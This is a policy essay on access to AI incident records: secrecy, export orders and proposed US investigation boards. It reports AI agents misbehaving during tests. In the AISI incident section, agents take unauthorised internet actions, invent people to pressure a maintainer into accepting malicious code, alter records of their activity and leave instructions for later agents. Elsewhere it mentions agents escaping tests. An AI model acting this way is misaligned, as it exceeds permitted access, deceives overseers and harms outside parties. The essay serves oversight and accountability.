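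American states are expanding the supply of outside AI experts without giving them a right to incident records. In September 2026 California adopted two laws that set standards for independent AI audits and create a register of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. New York has set up a research centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems and help review the safety frameworks that companies submit. As announced, neither arrangement entitles an expert to a developer's transcripts after an attack.

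Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers who pass an official vetting process obtain internal data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. A regulator sends the request, and the platform must comply or propose another way of providing the data. The EU's AI Act gives no equivalent right to researchers who want to study an incident.

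## What happens when the records of an AI incident are state secrets?

An AI developer's records are much harder to obtain once a government treats them as secret. That can happen when the developer supplies a military or intelligence agency, when officials test its models in a classified programme, or when the government issues an order on security grounds. The developer may then have no right to show an investigator what happened, even if it is willing to.

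### Contracts and classified tests

An AI agent's transcript can repeat whatever the agent read, so if a military agent reads classified reports, its transcript is likely to contain secrets. The model's supplier may not have a copy of the transcript, because an agency can run the model on its own closed network. American law also protects some unclassified military records. Under the United States Code's *Authority to withhold from public disclosure certain technical data*, the defence secretary may withhold technical data with a military or space use if exporting it would require a licence.

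In June 2026 President Trump told military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, which is likely to produce many more secret records. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs them to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff and to ensure that no company can disable a system they depend on. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum that centred on civil rights and privacy, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett's *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

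The new memorandum makes commanders and agency heads accountable for using AI lawfully. It also gave officials 90 days to issue a policy with reporting requirements, and a classified annex. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, complains that the document only pays lip service to constitutional rights. The public text defines "AI incident response", which includes analysing malfunctions and attacks, but never uses the term again, though the annex may. The public text gives no one outside the government a role in investigating an incident.

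Three days earlier, the White House had issued an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which tells agencies to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body. Developers can volunteer such a model for government testing, under nondisclosure terms, up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

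Some of this secrecy is sensible, since a detailed test result could show an attacker what to try. But if a model attacked a company a month after its release, an investigator would want to know whether government testers had seen it behave that way. The agencies must share their assessments with developers and researchers, but only "as appropriate".

The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if the user is a private company. The provider of such a system therefore has no duty under the Act to report a serious incident or to open its documentation to a regulator.

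The word "exclusively" limits this exclusion. A system sold to both armies and hospitals stays within the Act, and a military system comes within it if someone starts using it for civilian work. The exclusion also refers only to AI systems, not to general-purpose models, so the European Commission can probably still question a developer about a model it sells generally in Europe, even if an army uses the same model. The Commission would have much more trouble getting the army's transcripts. If someone died, the European Convention on Human Rights could still require the state to investigate, even where the AI Act doesn't apply.

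### An order with undisclosed reasons

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence that someone had found a narrow way around Fable's safeguards.

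The government did not publish the order or its reasons at the time. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department often tells companies privately that they need an export licence, usually for sales of chip technology to China. The U.S. Code also requires officials to withhold from the public some of the information they obtain under export-control law, unless the commerce secretary decides otherwise.

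The letter relied on a law about emerging technologies and a rule against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The law firm considered the use of these powers against every foreign person worldwide unprecedented. It noted that the Commerce Department had previously advised that using software remotely was not an export.

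Anthropic later said the concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to find several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could produce the same code. These results support Anthropic's view that the order was disproportionate. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials had other reasons for the order.

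On 26 June the government let about 100 vetted American organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the remaining controls. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The company also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate with it on protocols for future models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The commerce secretary kept the right to reimpose the controls.

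Four members of Congress from both parties had asked for the legal basis of the order, and a legal technology company with developers in Canada had sued. Lau and colleagues quote Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who was about to join OpenAI, as saying the government's requirements "are always a secret, even to the administration itself".

The order could have obstructed an investigation even though it did not make Anthropic's logs secret, because for 18 days the company would have needed a licence to let a foreign investigator run either model. The agreement that ended the dispute, as reported, also gives the government more information about misuse but includes no commitment to publish any of it.

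### The suit against Jeppesen

The government can also use secrecy to end a lawsuit that it was not originally part of. In 2007 foreign detainees sued Jeppesen Dataplan, an American flight-planning company. Five men alleged that the company had helped the CIA fly them to secret detention and torture abroad. Before Jeppesen had answered the complaint, the government joined the case and asked the court to dismiss it. The CIA's director, Michael Hayden, supported the request with a public statement and a secret one.

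A trial judge dismissed the suit in *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan, Inc.*, and three appeal judges revived it. In 2010, a larger panel of the Ninth Circuit dismissed it again by six votes to five. The majority applied the test from the Reynolds case and was satisfied that at least some of the information was genuinely secret. It said it could not reveal which information, but the government's claim covered, among other things, whether any private company had helped the CIA in its clandestine work.

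The majority did not treat the CIA's programme itself as a secret, because the president had already acknowledged it. The judges were also willing to assume that the men could prove their case from public documents, of which they had filed about 1,800 pages. But the judges thought Jeppesen could say almost nothing in its defence without revealing how the government does or does not run covert operations. They did not believe a trial judge could separate the secrets from the rest of the evidence, even by restricting what witnesses said.

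Judge Hawkins, writing for the five dissenters, objected that nobody could know what Jeppesen's defence would be, since the company had not yet offered one. He wanted the government to claim secrecy for particular pieces of evidence as the case went on. This seems the better approach. A witness might reveal something by accident, but a judge who sees the actual questions can exclude the dangerous ones and may find that the case can continue. The majority itself said that officials accused of serious wrongdoing may have a personal motive for secrecy. *Federal Civil Procedure* (2011), a case note, records that the Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

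The government has intervened in other private disputes. Crowell & Moring's *Government Assertion of State Secrets Privilege in Private Party Litigation* (2017) describes the government's request to dismiss a $69 million suit against AECOM National Security Programs. In another case, the government did not have to win a ruling on secrecy to end the dispute. A company dropped its claims after the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence declared that the suit could gravely damage national security, according to WilmerHale's *Defending State Law Claims That Implicate National Security* (2023).

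### The same steps with an agent's transcript

None of these disputes was about an AI agent's logs, so their consequences for an AI supplier are a matter of inference. Suppose that the hospital in the invented case is an American military hospital preparing for casualties from a secret operation. The agent cancels the heart drug, two civilian patients die, and their families sue the supplier. The case might go as follows:

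1. The families ask for the transcript. It shows the faulty stock count, but also how many wounded the hospital expected and when.
2. The government joins the case, perhaps before the supplier has replied to the claim. The defence secretary formally claims the state secrets privilege and explains the danger to the judge in a secret statement.
3. The judge decides whether disclosure would really endanger national security. It is not enough that someone has classified the transcript.
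4. If the claim succeeds, the judge considers whether the case can continue without the secret parts. The stock count and the agent's reasoning about it might be separable from the casualty estimates.
5. If they are not, the families may be unable to prove that the agent was at fault, or the supplier may be unable to show that the hospital gave it bad instructions. The judge could dismiss the case for either reason, or because any trial would risk exposing the operation.

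These families would have a better chance than the men who sued Jeppesen. The government would not confirm that Jeppesen had worked for the CIA at all, but a military hospital's contract for ordering software would probably be public, so the secret would cover one operation rather than the whole relationship.

The supplier could still benefit from secrecy it had not asked for, because if it had something to hide, it could leave the government to make the case for withholding the transcript. Only the government can waive the privilege, so the supplier could not publish the transcript even if it wanted to.

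### The UK institute's report on itself

A state body can decide to publish an account of its own incident. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what advanced models can do, including whether they could help with cyberattacks. On 28 July 2026, its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped the tests and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert.

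AISI's *Incident Report* describes a staff review of the records of 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. The agent then edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Another agent left public messages with instructions that later agents found and used.

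The institute accepted some of the blame. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters, as evaluators commonly did, and it had not reconsidered the risk quickly enough as models improved. Some prompts were wrong and led agents to treat the task as unsolvable within its rules. The institute called the episode a serious incident that warranted "scrutiny, transparency, and action", quoted in Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*.

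This is a fuller and more self-critical account than a body under investigation usually gives, but it is not independent. AISI held the transcripts and decided which actions to count. Its finding that no real-world harm resulted depends mainly on its own search, although GitHub, the site that hosted the software project, confirmed that some of the actions had broken GitHub's rules. AISI said it intended to have METR, which had investigated the OpenAI attack, carry out an outside review, but METR does not appear to have published one by early December.

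AISI may also have had less choice about publishing than an intelligence agency would, because the maintainer had already seen the malicious code and the agents' messages were on a public website. If the same thing happened in one of the NSA's classified tests and left no public trace, the June executive order would not require the agency to tell anyone outside the government.

### Who could examine secret records?

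When the Ninth Circuit dismissed the Jeppesen suit, it suggested other remedies. The government could compensate the plaintiffs itself, or Congress could vote to pay them. Payment would help them but would not necessarily establish what had happened. The judges also mentioned investigations by Congress and by **inspectors general**, officials who investigate the agencies they belong to.

Congress created the CIA's inspector general to start investigations independently. The office reviewed the agency's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects in 2004, and a redacted version of its report later became public. An inspector general can read classified files and demand documents from contractors, so the office could probably get an AI agent's transcript from either the CIA or its supplier. However, the CIA's director can stop an investigation to protect vital national security interests,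 but must then explain the decision to the congressional intelligence committees. A president can also dismiss inspectors general, and Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025.

An inspector general's staff might not know how to re-run a model or interpret the results. **Cleared investigators**, outside specialists whom the government has approved to see secrets, could do that work. Some could come from the reserve of AI experts from outside government that the June memorandum orders officials to set up, although the reserve is meant to support the agencies, not to scrutinise them. The government also decides who receives a clearance and can withdraw it. Cleared investigators would need a legal guarantee of access for the whole inquiry, and the right to say publicly that an agency had refused them something, even if they could not say what.

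Congress could also allow **closed hearings** in civil cases, as Parliament did in Britain. American judges can already handle secret material safely. All 27 active judges of the Ninth Circuit had access to top secret papers when they considered whether to rehear the Jeppesen case. But the court used them to decide that there could be no trial, not whether the men were telling the truth. With closed hearings, the families in the hospital case might win or lose on the facts, though they would have to trust a judgment they could only partly read.

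A published **gist** would be more useful to civilian hospitals whose agents might have the same fault. It might also be easier to write safely than in the Thompson inquest, because the cause of an AI failure may have little to do with the information being kept secret. An investigator could report that the agent had trusted a faulty stock count and cancelled a standing order without asking a pharmacist, and leave out the operation.

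An enemy might be able to exploit a published fault, so the gist might have to wait until the supplier had fixed the military system. Readers would still have to trust whoever wrote the gist. Investigators could reduce the need for that trust by rerunning the same model with invented casualty figures and publishing the new transcripts. If the agent still cancelled the order, other hospitals could repeat the test on their own systems without learning anything about the operation.

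## Should a permanent public board investigate serious AI incidents?

A permanent board would be worth having because it could examine an AI incident without waiting for the developer to invite it. But it would need stronger rights to obtain records than the bills before Congress in late 2026 clearly provide.

Two of those bills would create a board: Senator Ed Markey's Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act, from September 2026, and the ROOT CAUSE Act, which Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres introduced in November. Two others would instead make developers open their records to auditors or officials: the FRONTIER Act of Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal.

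| | Markey | ROOT CAUSE | FRONTIER | Risk Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who investigates | Five members, chosen by the president and confirmed by the Senate | A board inside the federal cybersecurity agency | Private assessors licensed by the Commerce Department | Nobody; the Energy Department tests models |
| Trigger | Major cyber incidents and near misses | Major cyber incidents, by majority vote | Commerce can order an assessment after an incident | None |
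| Power over records | Subpoena | No subpoena reported | Assessors get all the records they reasonably need | Developers supply material on request |
| Duty to keep transcripts | None reported | None reported | None | None |
| Publication | Findings and recommendations | Recommendations; no duty to publish reported | Redacted assessments | Reports to developers and Congress |
| Use in court | No rule reported | Reviews do not assign liability | No restriction | No rule |
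| Would the Hugging Face attack qualify? | Uncertain | Probably, if the board voted for it | Probably | It fits the definition, but no inquiry follows |
| Status in early December 2026 | Introduced | Introduced | Under revision | In committee |

### Who would investigate

Markey's board would resemble the NTSB in how its members are appointed, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. The board would not regulate anyone, so it would have no past approvals to defend.

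Luttrell and Torres would put their board inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Their bill includes rules on membership and conflicts of interest, according to Infosecurity Magazine. DHS dismissed the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2025. The department had asked Congress to give that board a statutory basis in *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), but Congress had not done so. A statute would stop officials from abolishing the new board with a memo, but the board might still have to criticise CISA's response to an attack while depending on CISA for staff and money.

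The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) relies on private firms. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether the developer follows its published safety framework. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need a licensed assessor to judge whether its safeguards are adequate.

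An under secretary of commerce would license the assessors and could order an extra assessment after an incident. That assessment is the closest the bill comes to an incident inquiry, but the bill does not bar the developer's regular assessor from conducting it. That assessor might have approved the safeguards that failed, and could lose its licence over the failure unless it had identified the problem beforehand and recommended an adequate remedy.

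The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would have the Energy Department test advanced models to estimate how likely they are to cause an incident, but it does not provide for investigating incidents after they happen.

### Would an escape from a test qualify?

The attack on Hugging Face began in one of OpenAI's own tests, so a law that excludes testing could miss a similar attack. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and only systems offered to third parties. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face used an unreleased model.

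The FRONTIER Act is much better on this point. A developer would have to report any "loss of control" of a frontier model within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred. California's law requires a report of lost control only if someone dies or is injured, but the federal bill has no such condition. The bill's only exception for tests is in its separate category for deception, and it covers only tests designed to elicit deception.

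A company could still argue that the bill does not apply to an incident. The bill covers models "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce", and a developer might argue that a research model under test is neither. That argument looks weak, because the report must state whether the incident involved internal use. A developer has a better argument if its agents never leave its network, as when OpenAI's agents took over one of its research clusters. The bill does not define loss of control, so the developer could say it never lost control because it could have switched the agents off at any time.

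By contrast, Hawley and Blumenthal's definition is too broad. It counts any system that behaves contrary to its operators' instructions, which would include a chatbot that ignored a word limit. This matters little while the definition only guides testing, but a board that had to investigate every such case would have no time for other work.

SC Media describes escapes from test environments as a main target of Markey's bill. However, ExecutiveGov, a news site about the federal government, reports that the board would examine major incidents involving federal civilian systems and other systems, "particularly those supporting critical infrastructure". Hugging Face is a private company, so whether its case qualifies would depend on how broadly "particularly" is interpreted. The board could also study near misses, which might include an escape that a developer contained.

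The ROOT CAUSE board would cover major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI, and would publish its criteria for choosing which to review, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. Requiring a majority vote to open each review lets the board focus on the most important cases, but it also lets members avoid an awkward one. Congress could keep the vote for ordinary cases and require a review whenever an AI agent breaks into an outside organisation.

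### Getting the records and keeping them

Markey's board could subpoena evidence and witnesses. Published accounts of the ROOT CAUSE Act mention rules on access to information but no subpoena power, and describe a board without enforcement authority. If Congress passed the act in that form, a developer could probably refuse to cooperate, as companies could with the Cyber Safety Review Board.

FRONTIER's assessors would have a right to unredacted records, staff and systems, and a developer that refused could be fined up to $1 million a day. The Commerce Department and the attorney general could obtain the assessor's full report and supporting material. The annual auditors would have similar access, but the developer could forbid them to copy documents or even take notes. Those limits may be tolerable for an auditor checking procedures, but an investigator who has to compare thousands of transcripts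 could hardly work under them.

The Risk Evaluation Act would give officials the most access to the model itself. They could demand its code, training data and weights, and a developer that refused could not release the model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill's list of materials does not mention transcripts or staff messages, which investigators would need to learn what an agent did and who had ignored a warning.

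None of the four bills clearly requires a developer to keep its transcripts after an incident. FRONTIER protects audit reports, assessments and their supporting material, but this would not cover a transcript that no assessor has yet requested. If a board took several weeks to vote for an inquiry, routine deletion could destroy the logs before the board issued a subpoena. The simplest remedy would be an automatic duty to preserve everything relevant as soon as a developer suspects an incident, even before it files a report.

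The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would improve the quality of the logs. It would give the government's standards institute a year to write standards for tamper-proof records of agents' actions, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). CISA would work to apply them in federal civilian agencies. But investigators can't rely on even a tamper-proof log if its owner is allowed to delete it.

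Investigators also need people to tell them which records to ask for. FRONTIER would let members of the public, and so presumably employees, report incidents confidentially. But *Congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, a forum post, objects that the bill contains no protection for whistleblowers.

### What the public and the courts would see

Markey's board would have to publish its findings and recommendations. FRONTIER would require a developer to publish a redacted version of each regular assessment and describe what kind of material it had removed and why. If officials thought a redaction too broad, the under secretary could read the original in private and decide. It is unclear whether the duty to publish extends to an extra assessment ordered after an incident. The public might learn about the incident itself only from annual summaries, starting in 2028, that omit company names.

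The bills do less to limit how courts may use the results. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the ROOT CAUSE board's reviews would not assign civil or criminal liability. But an injured person might still be able to cite a review in a lawsuit, which the law on NTSB reports prohibits. FRONTIER has no such prohibition, and it lets an assessor refer violations directly to the attorney general, which could make a developer's staff more guarded.

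Any of these bills that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists no action on Hawley and Blumenthal's bill after its referral to a committee in September 2025. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Obernolte. The original would have stopped states from imposing new incident reporting, audit and transparency duties on developers. The new version would override only weaker state laws and expand incident reporting.

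### Boards in Australia and Britain

Australia already has something close to the ROOT CAUSE board. Its Cyber Security Act 2024 created a Cyber Incident Review Board to study serious attacks without assigning blame. The board can require documents from an organisation that has not supplied them voluntarily, but a minister must approve the terms of each review. The board may soon have a relevant case. SC Media reports that OpenAI confirmed its agents had accessed a statistics portal used by Australia's social services agency. The board could obtain the portal's logs, but the agents' transcripts are presumably in the United States, where an Australian notice would be hard to enforce.

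Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who investigate incidents involving self-driving vehicles, with powers to enter premises and seize evidence. Like air accident investigators, they look for causes rather than assign blame. Britain has no equivalent body for AI agents.

### The case for a board

A developer under investigation has a stake in how far the inquiry goes. A board with its own mandate could examine the safeguards and training that OpenAI's agreement put off limits, and would not need the company to invite it back.

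A permanent board could also compare incidents. The break-ins at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute all happened during cybersecurity tests with mistakes in their design or setup. Separate inquiries may treat each mistake as an isolated error. A board with the records of all three could investigate whether agents are generally more likely to break out when a task seems impossible, and warn every other tester if they are.

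Existing authorities are poorly placed to investigate serious AI incidents because they mostly look for violations, and an incident can have important causes without involving any violation.

### The objections and the replies

Companies can reasonably worry that a board's collection of model weights and detailed attack transcripts would attract thieves, and that a careless report could teach others how to repeat an attack. In most inquiries, investigators could run the model on the developer's machines without moving the weights. They would need their own secure copy of the transcripts so that nobody could alter the evidence later. The board could delay publishing a dangerous method until the affected companies had fixed the flaw, while still reporting the management failures that allowed the incident.

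Another objection is that a subpoena power would make companies less candid. OpenAI's researchers talked openly to invited outsiders, and they might have said much less to a federal board with lawyers in the room. Developers might also write fewer things down or stop volunteering information about small incidents. This is a real drawback, and Markey's bill addresses part of it by letting people report near misses anonymously.

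Congress could go further by keeping interviews with the board out of court. The protection should not cover transcripts and emails that existed before the inquiry, because a company could then keep damaging evidence from an injured person by giving it to the board. The objection is also weaker for serious incidents, where companies already expect lawsuits and consult lawyers.

**Expertise** is a harder problem because few people can analyse thousands of agent transcripts, and AI companies pay them far more than the government does. CISA's workforce fell from about 3,300 to 2,389 during 2025, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Ask GAO to Examine CISA Staffing Cuts*. The administration later proposed cutting nearly 900 more positions, then said it wanted to recruit about 600 people. A board housed at CISA could start with almost no staff to carry out its broad duties.

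The board would not need hundreds of specialists at first. Three researchers reconstructed most of the Hugging Face attack in about a month with the help of AI. A small permanent staff could bring in outside experts for each case, as long as they had no financial tie to the developer. The board would need its own computing budget so that it did not have to rely on free use of the developer's models.

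A board's work could **conflict with a criminal inquiry**. Its interviews might alert a suspect, and a witness who fears prosecution may refuse to talk to anyone. American aviation law offers a workable rule. If the attorney general finds signs that an accident was an intentional crime, the FBI takes priority, but the NTSB can continue its own work. This might suit AI incidents even better, because two agencies can work from exact copies of a transcript without competing for access, as they would over an engine that only one of them can dismantle. Investigators may not know at first whether a person told the AI agents to attack, so the board should secure the records in every case and let prosecutors ask it to delay interviews or publication.

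The complaint about duplication is partly right. Under the bills as introduced, one incident could require a report to the Commerce Department within 72 hours under FRONTIER and another to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days under the Kill Switch Act. A third bill, described in Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, would add a report to Commerce within seven days. Congress should require a single report that agencies share.

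But reporting an incident is different from investigating it, and a regulator's own decisions may need investigating. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the White House was considering a watchdog to vet models with industry input. If such a body approved a model that later attacked a hospital, someone else would have to examine the approval. The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, a new group of House members, plans to assess the causes of incidents through contacts in industry and government. It could brief Congress quickly, but it could not independently check what those contacts said.

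Political control of the board is the objection with the least satisfactory answer. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that President Trump has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". He also removed a member of the NTSB during a major investigation. A president who opposed an inquiry could choose sympathetic members for Markey's board or leave seats empty. An administration could also use the board to harass a company it disliked.

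Senate confirmation and a balance of parties would help, but a formally independent board can still fail to act. Congress could reduce that risk by letting career staff secure records without a board vote and by setting a deadline for publishing the facts. Members could then dispute the conclusions, but they could not easily keep the facts from the public. These rules would protect against inaction better than the ROOT CAUSE model, which requires a majority to agree before an inquiry begins.

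### Stronger terms for voluntary inquiries

Nonprofit researchers would have useful work to do even if Congress created a board, and more if it did not. They can start within days, examine incidents too small for a federal inquiry, work with developers in several countries and criticise the board. Their main weakness is the agreement they work under, which developers could improve now without a new law.

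A good agreement would contain at least these terms, some of which adapt FRONTIER's rules for auditors and assessors:

1. The developer preserves all transcripts, model versions and relevant staff messages as soon as it suspects an incident.
2. The investigators choose the period they study. They may ask about training, safeguards and management decisions as well as the agents' actions.
3. They get timely access to the records, staff and systems they reasonably need. They can search the logs themselves and draw random samples, so that the developer does not select the evidence.
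4. They can re-run the model, on the developer's premises if necessary. If that is too dangerous, the developer explains why and keeps the model intact for a later test.
5. The organisation that suffered the harm can submit its own logs and comment on the facts before publication.
6. The developer can redact only for listed reasons, such as security or trade secrets. It states the reason for each redaction, and an outsider whom both sides trust settles disputes.
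7. The developer cannot veto the report. The investigators may publish a list of everything it refused to provide.
8. Any payment is fixed in advance and does not depend on the findings. The investigators can use models and computers from another source.
9. Nothing in the agreement stops the investigators from answering a subpoena or reporting a danger to the authorities.

OpenAI's inquiry partly met some of these terms. The third and seventh would probably matter most, because a developer that controls both the evidence and the report can keep outsiders from noticing what is missing.

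Developers have little reason to accept such terms once an incident has happened and they know what the records contain. They might accept them in advance, to reassure customers or to avoid a stricter law. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers how they respond to incidents. If a company put these terms in its framework, the government could fine it for breaking them, and investigators would not have to negotiate for access during a crisis.
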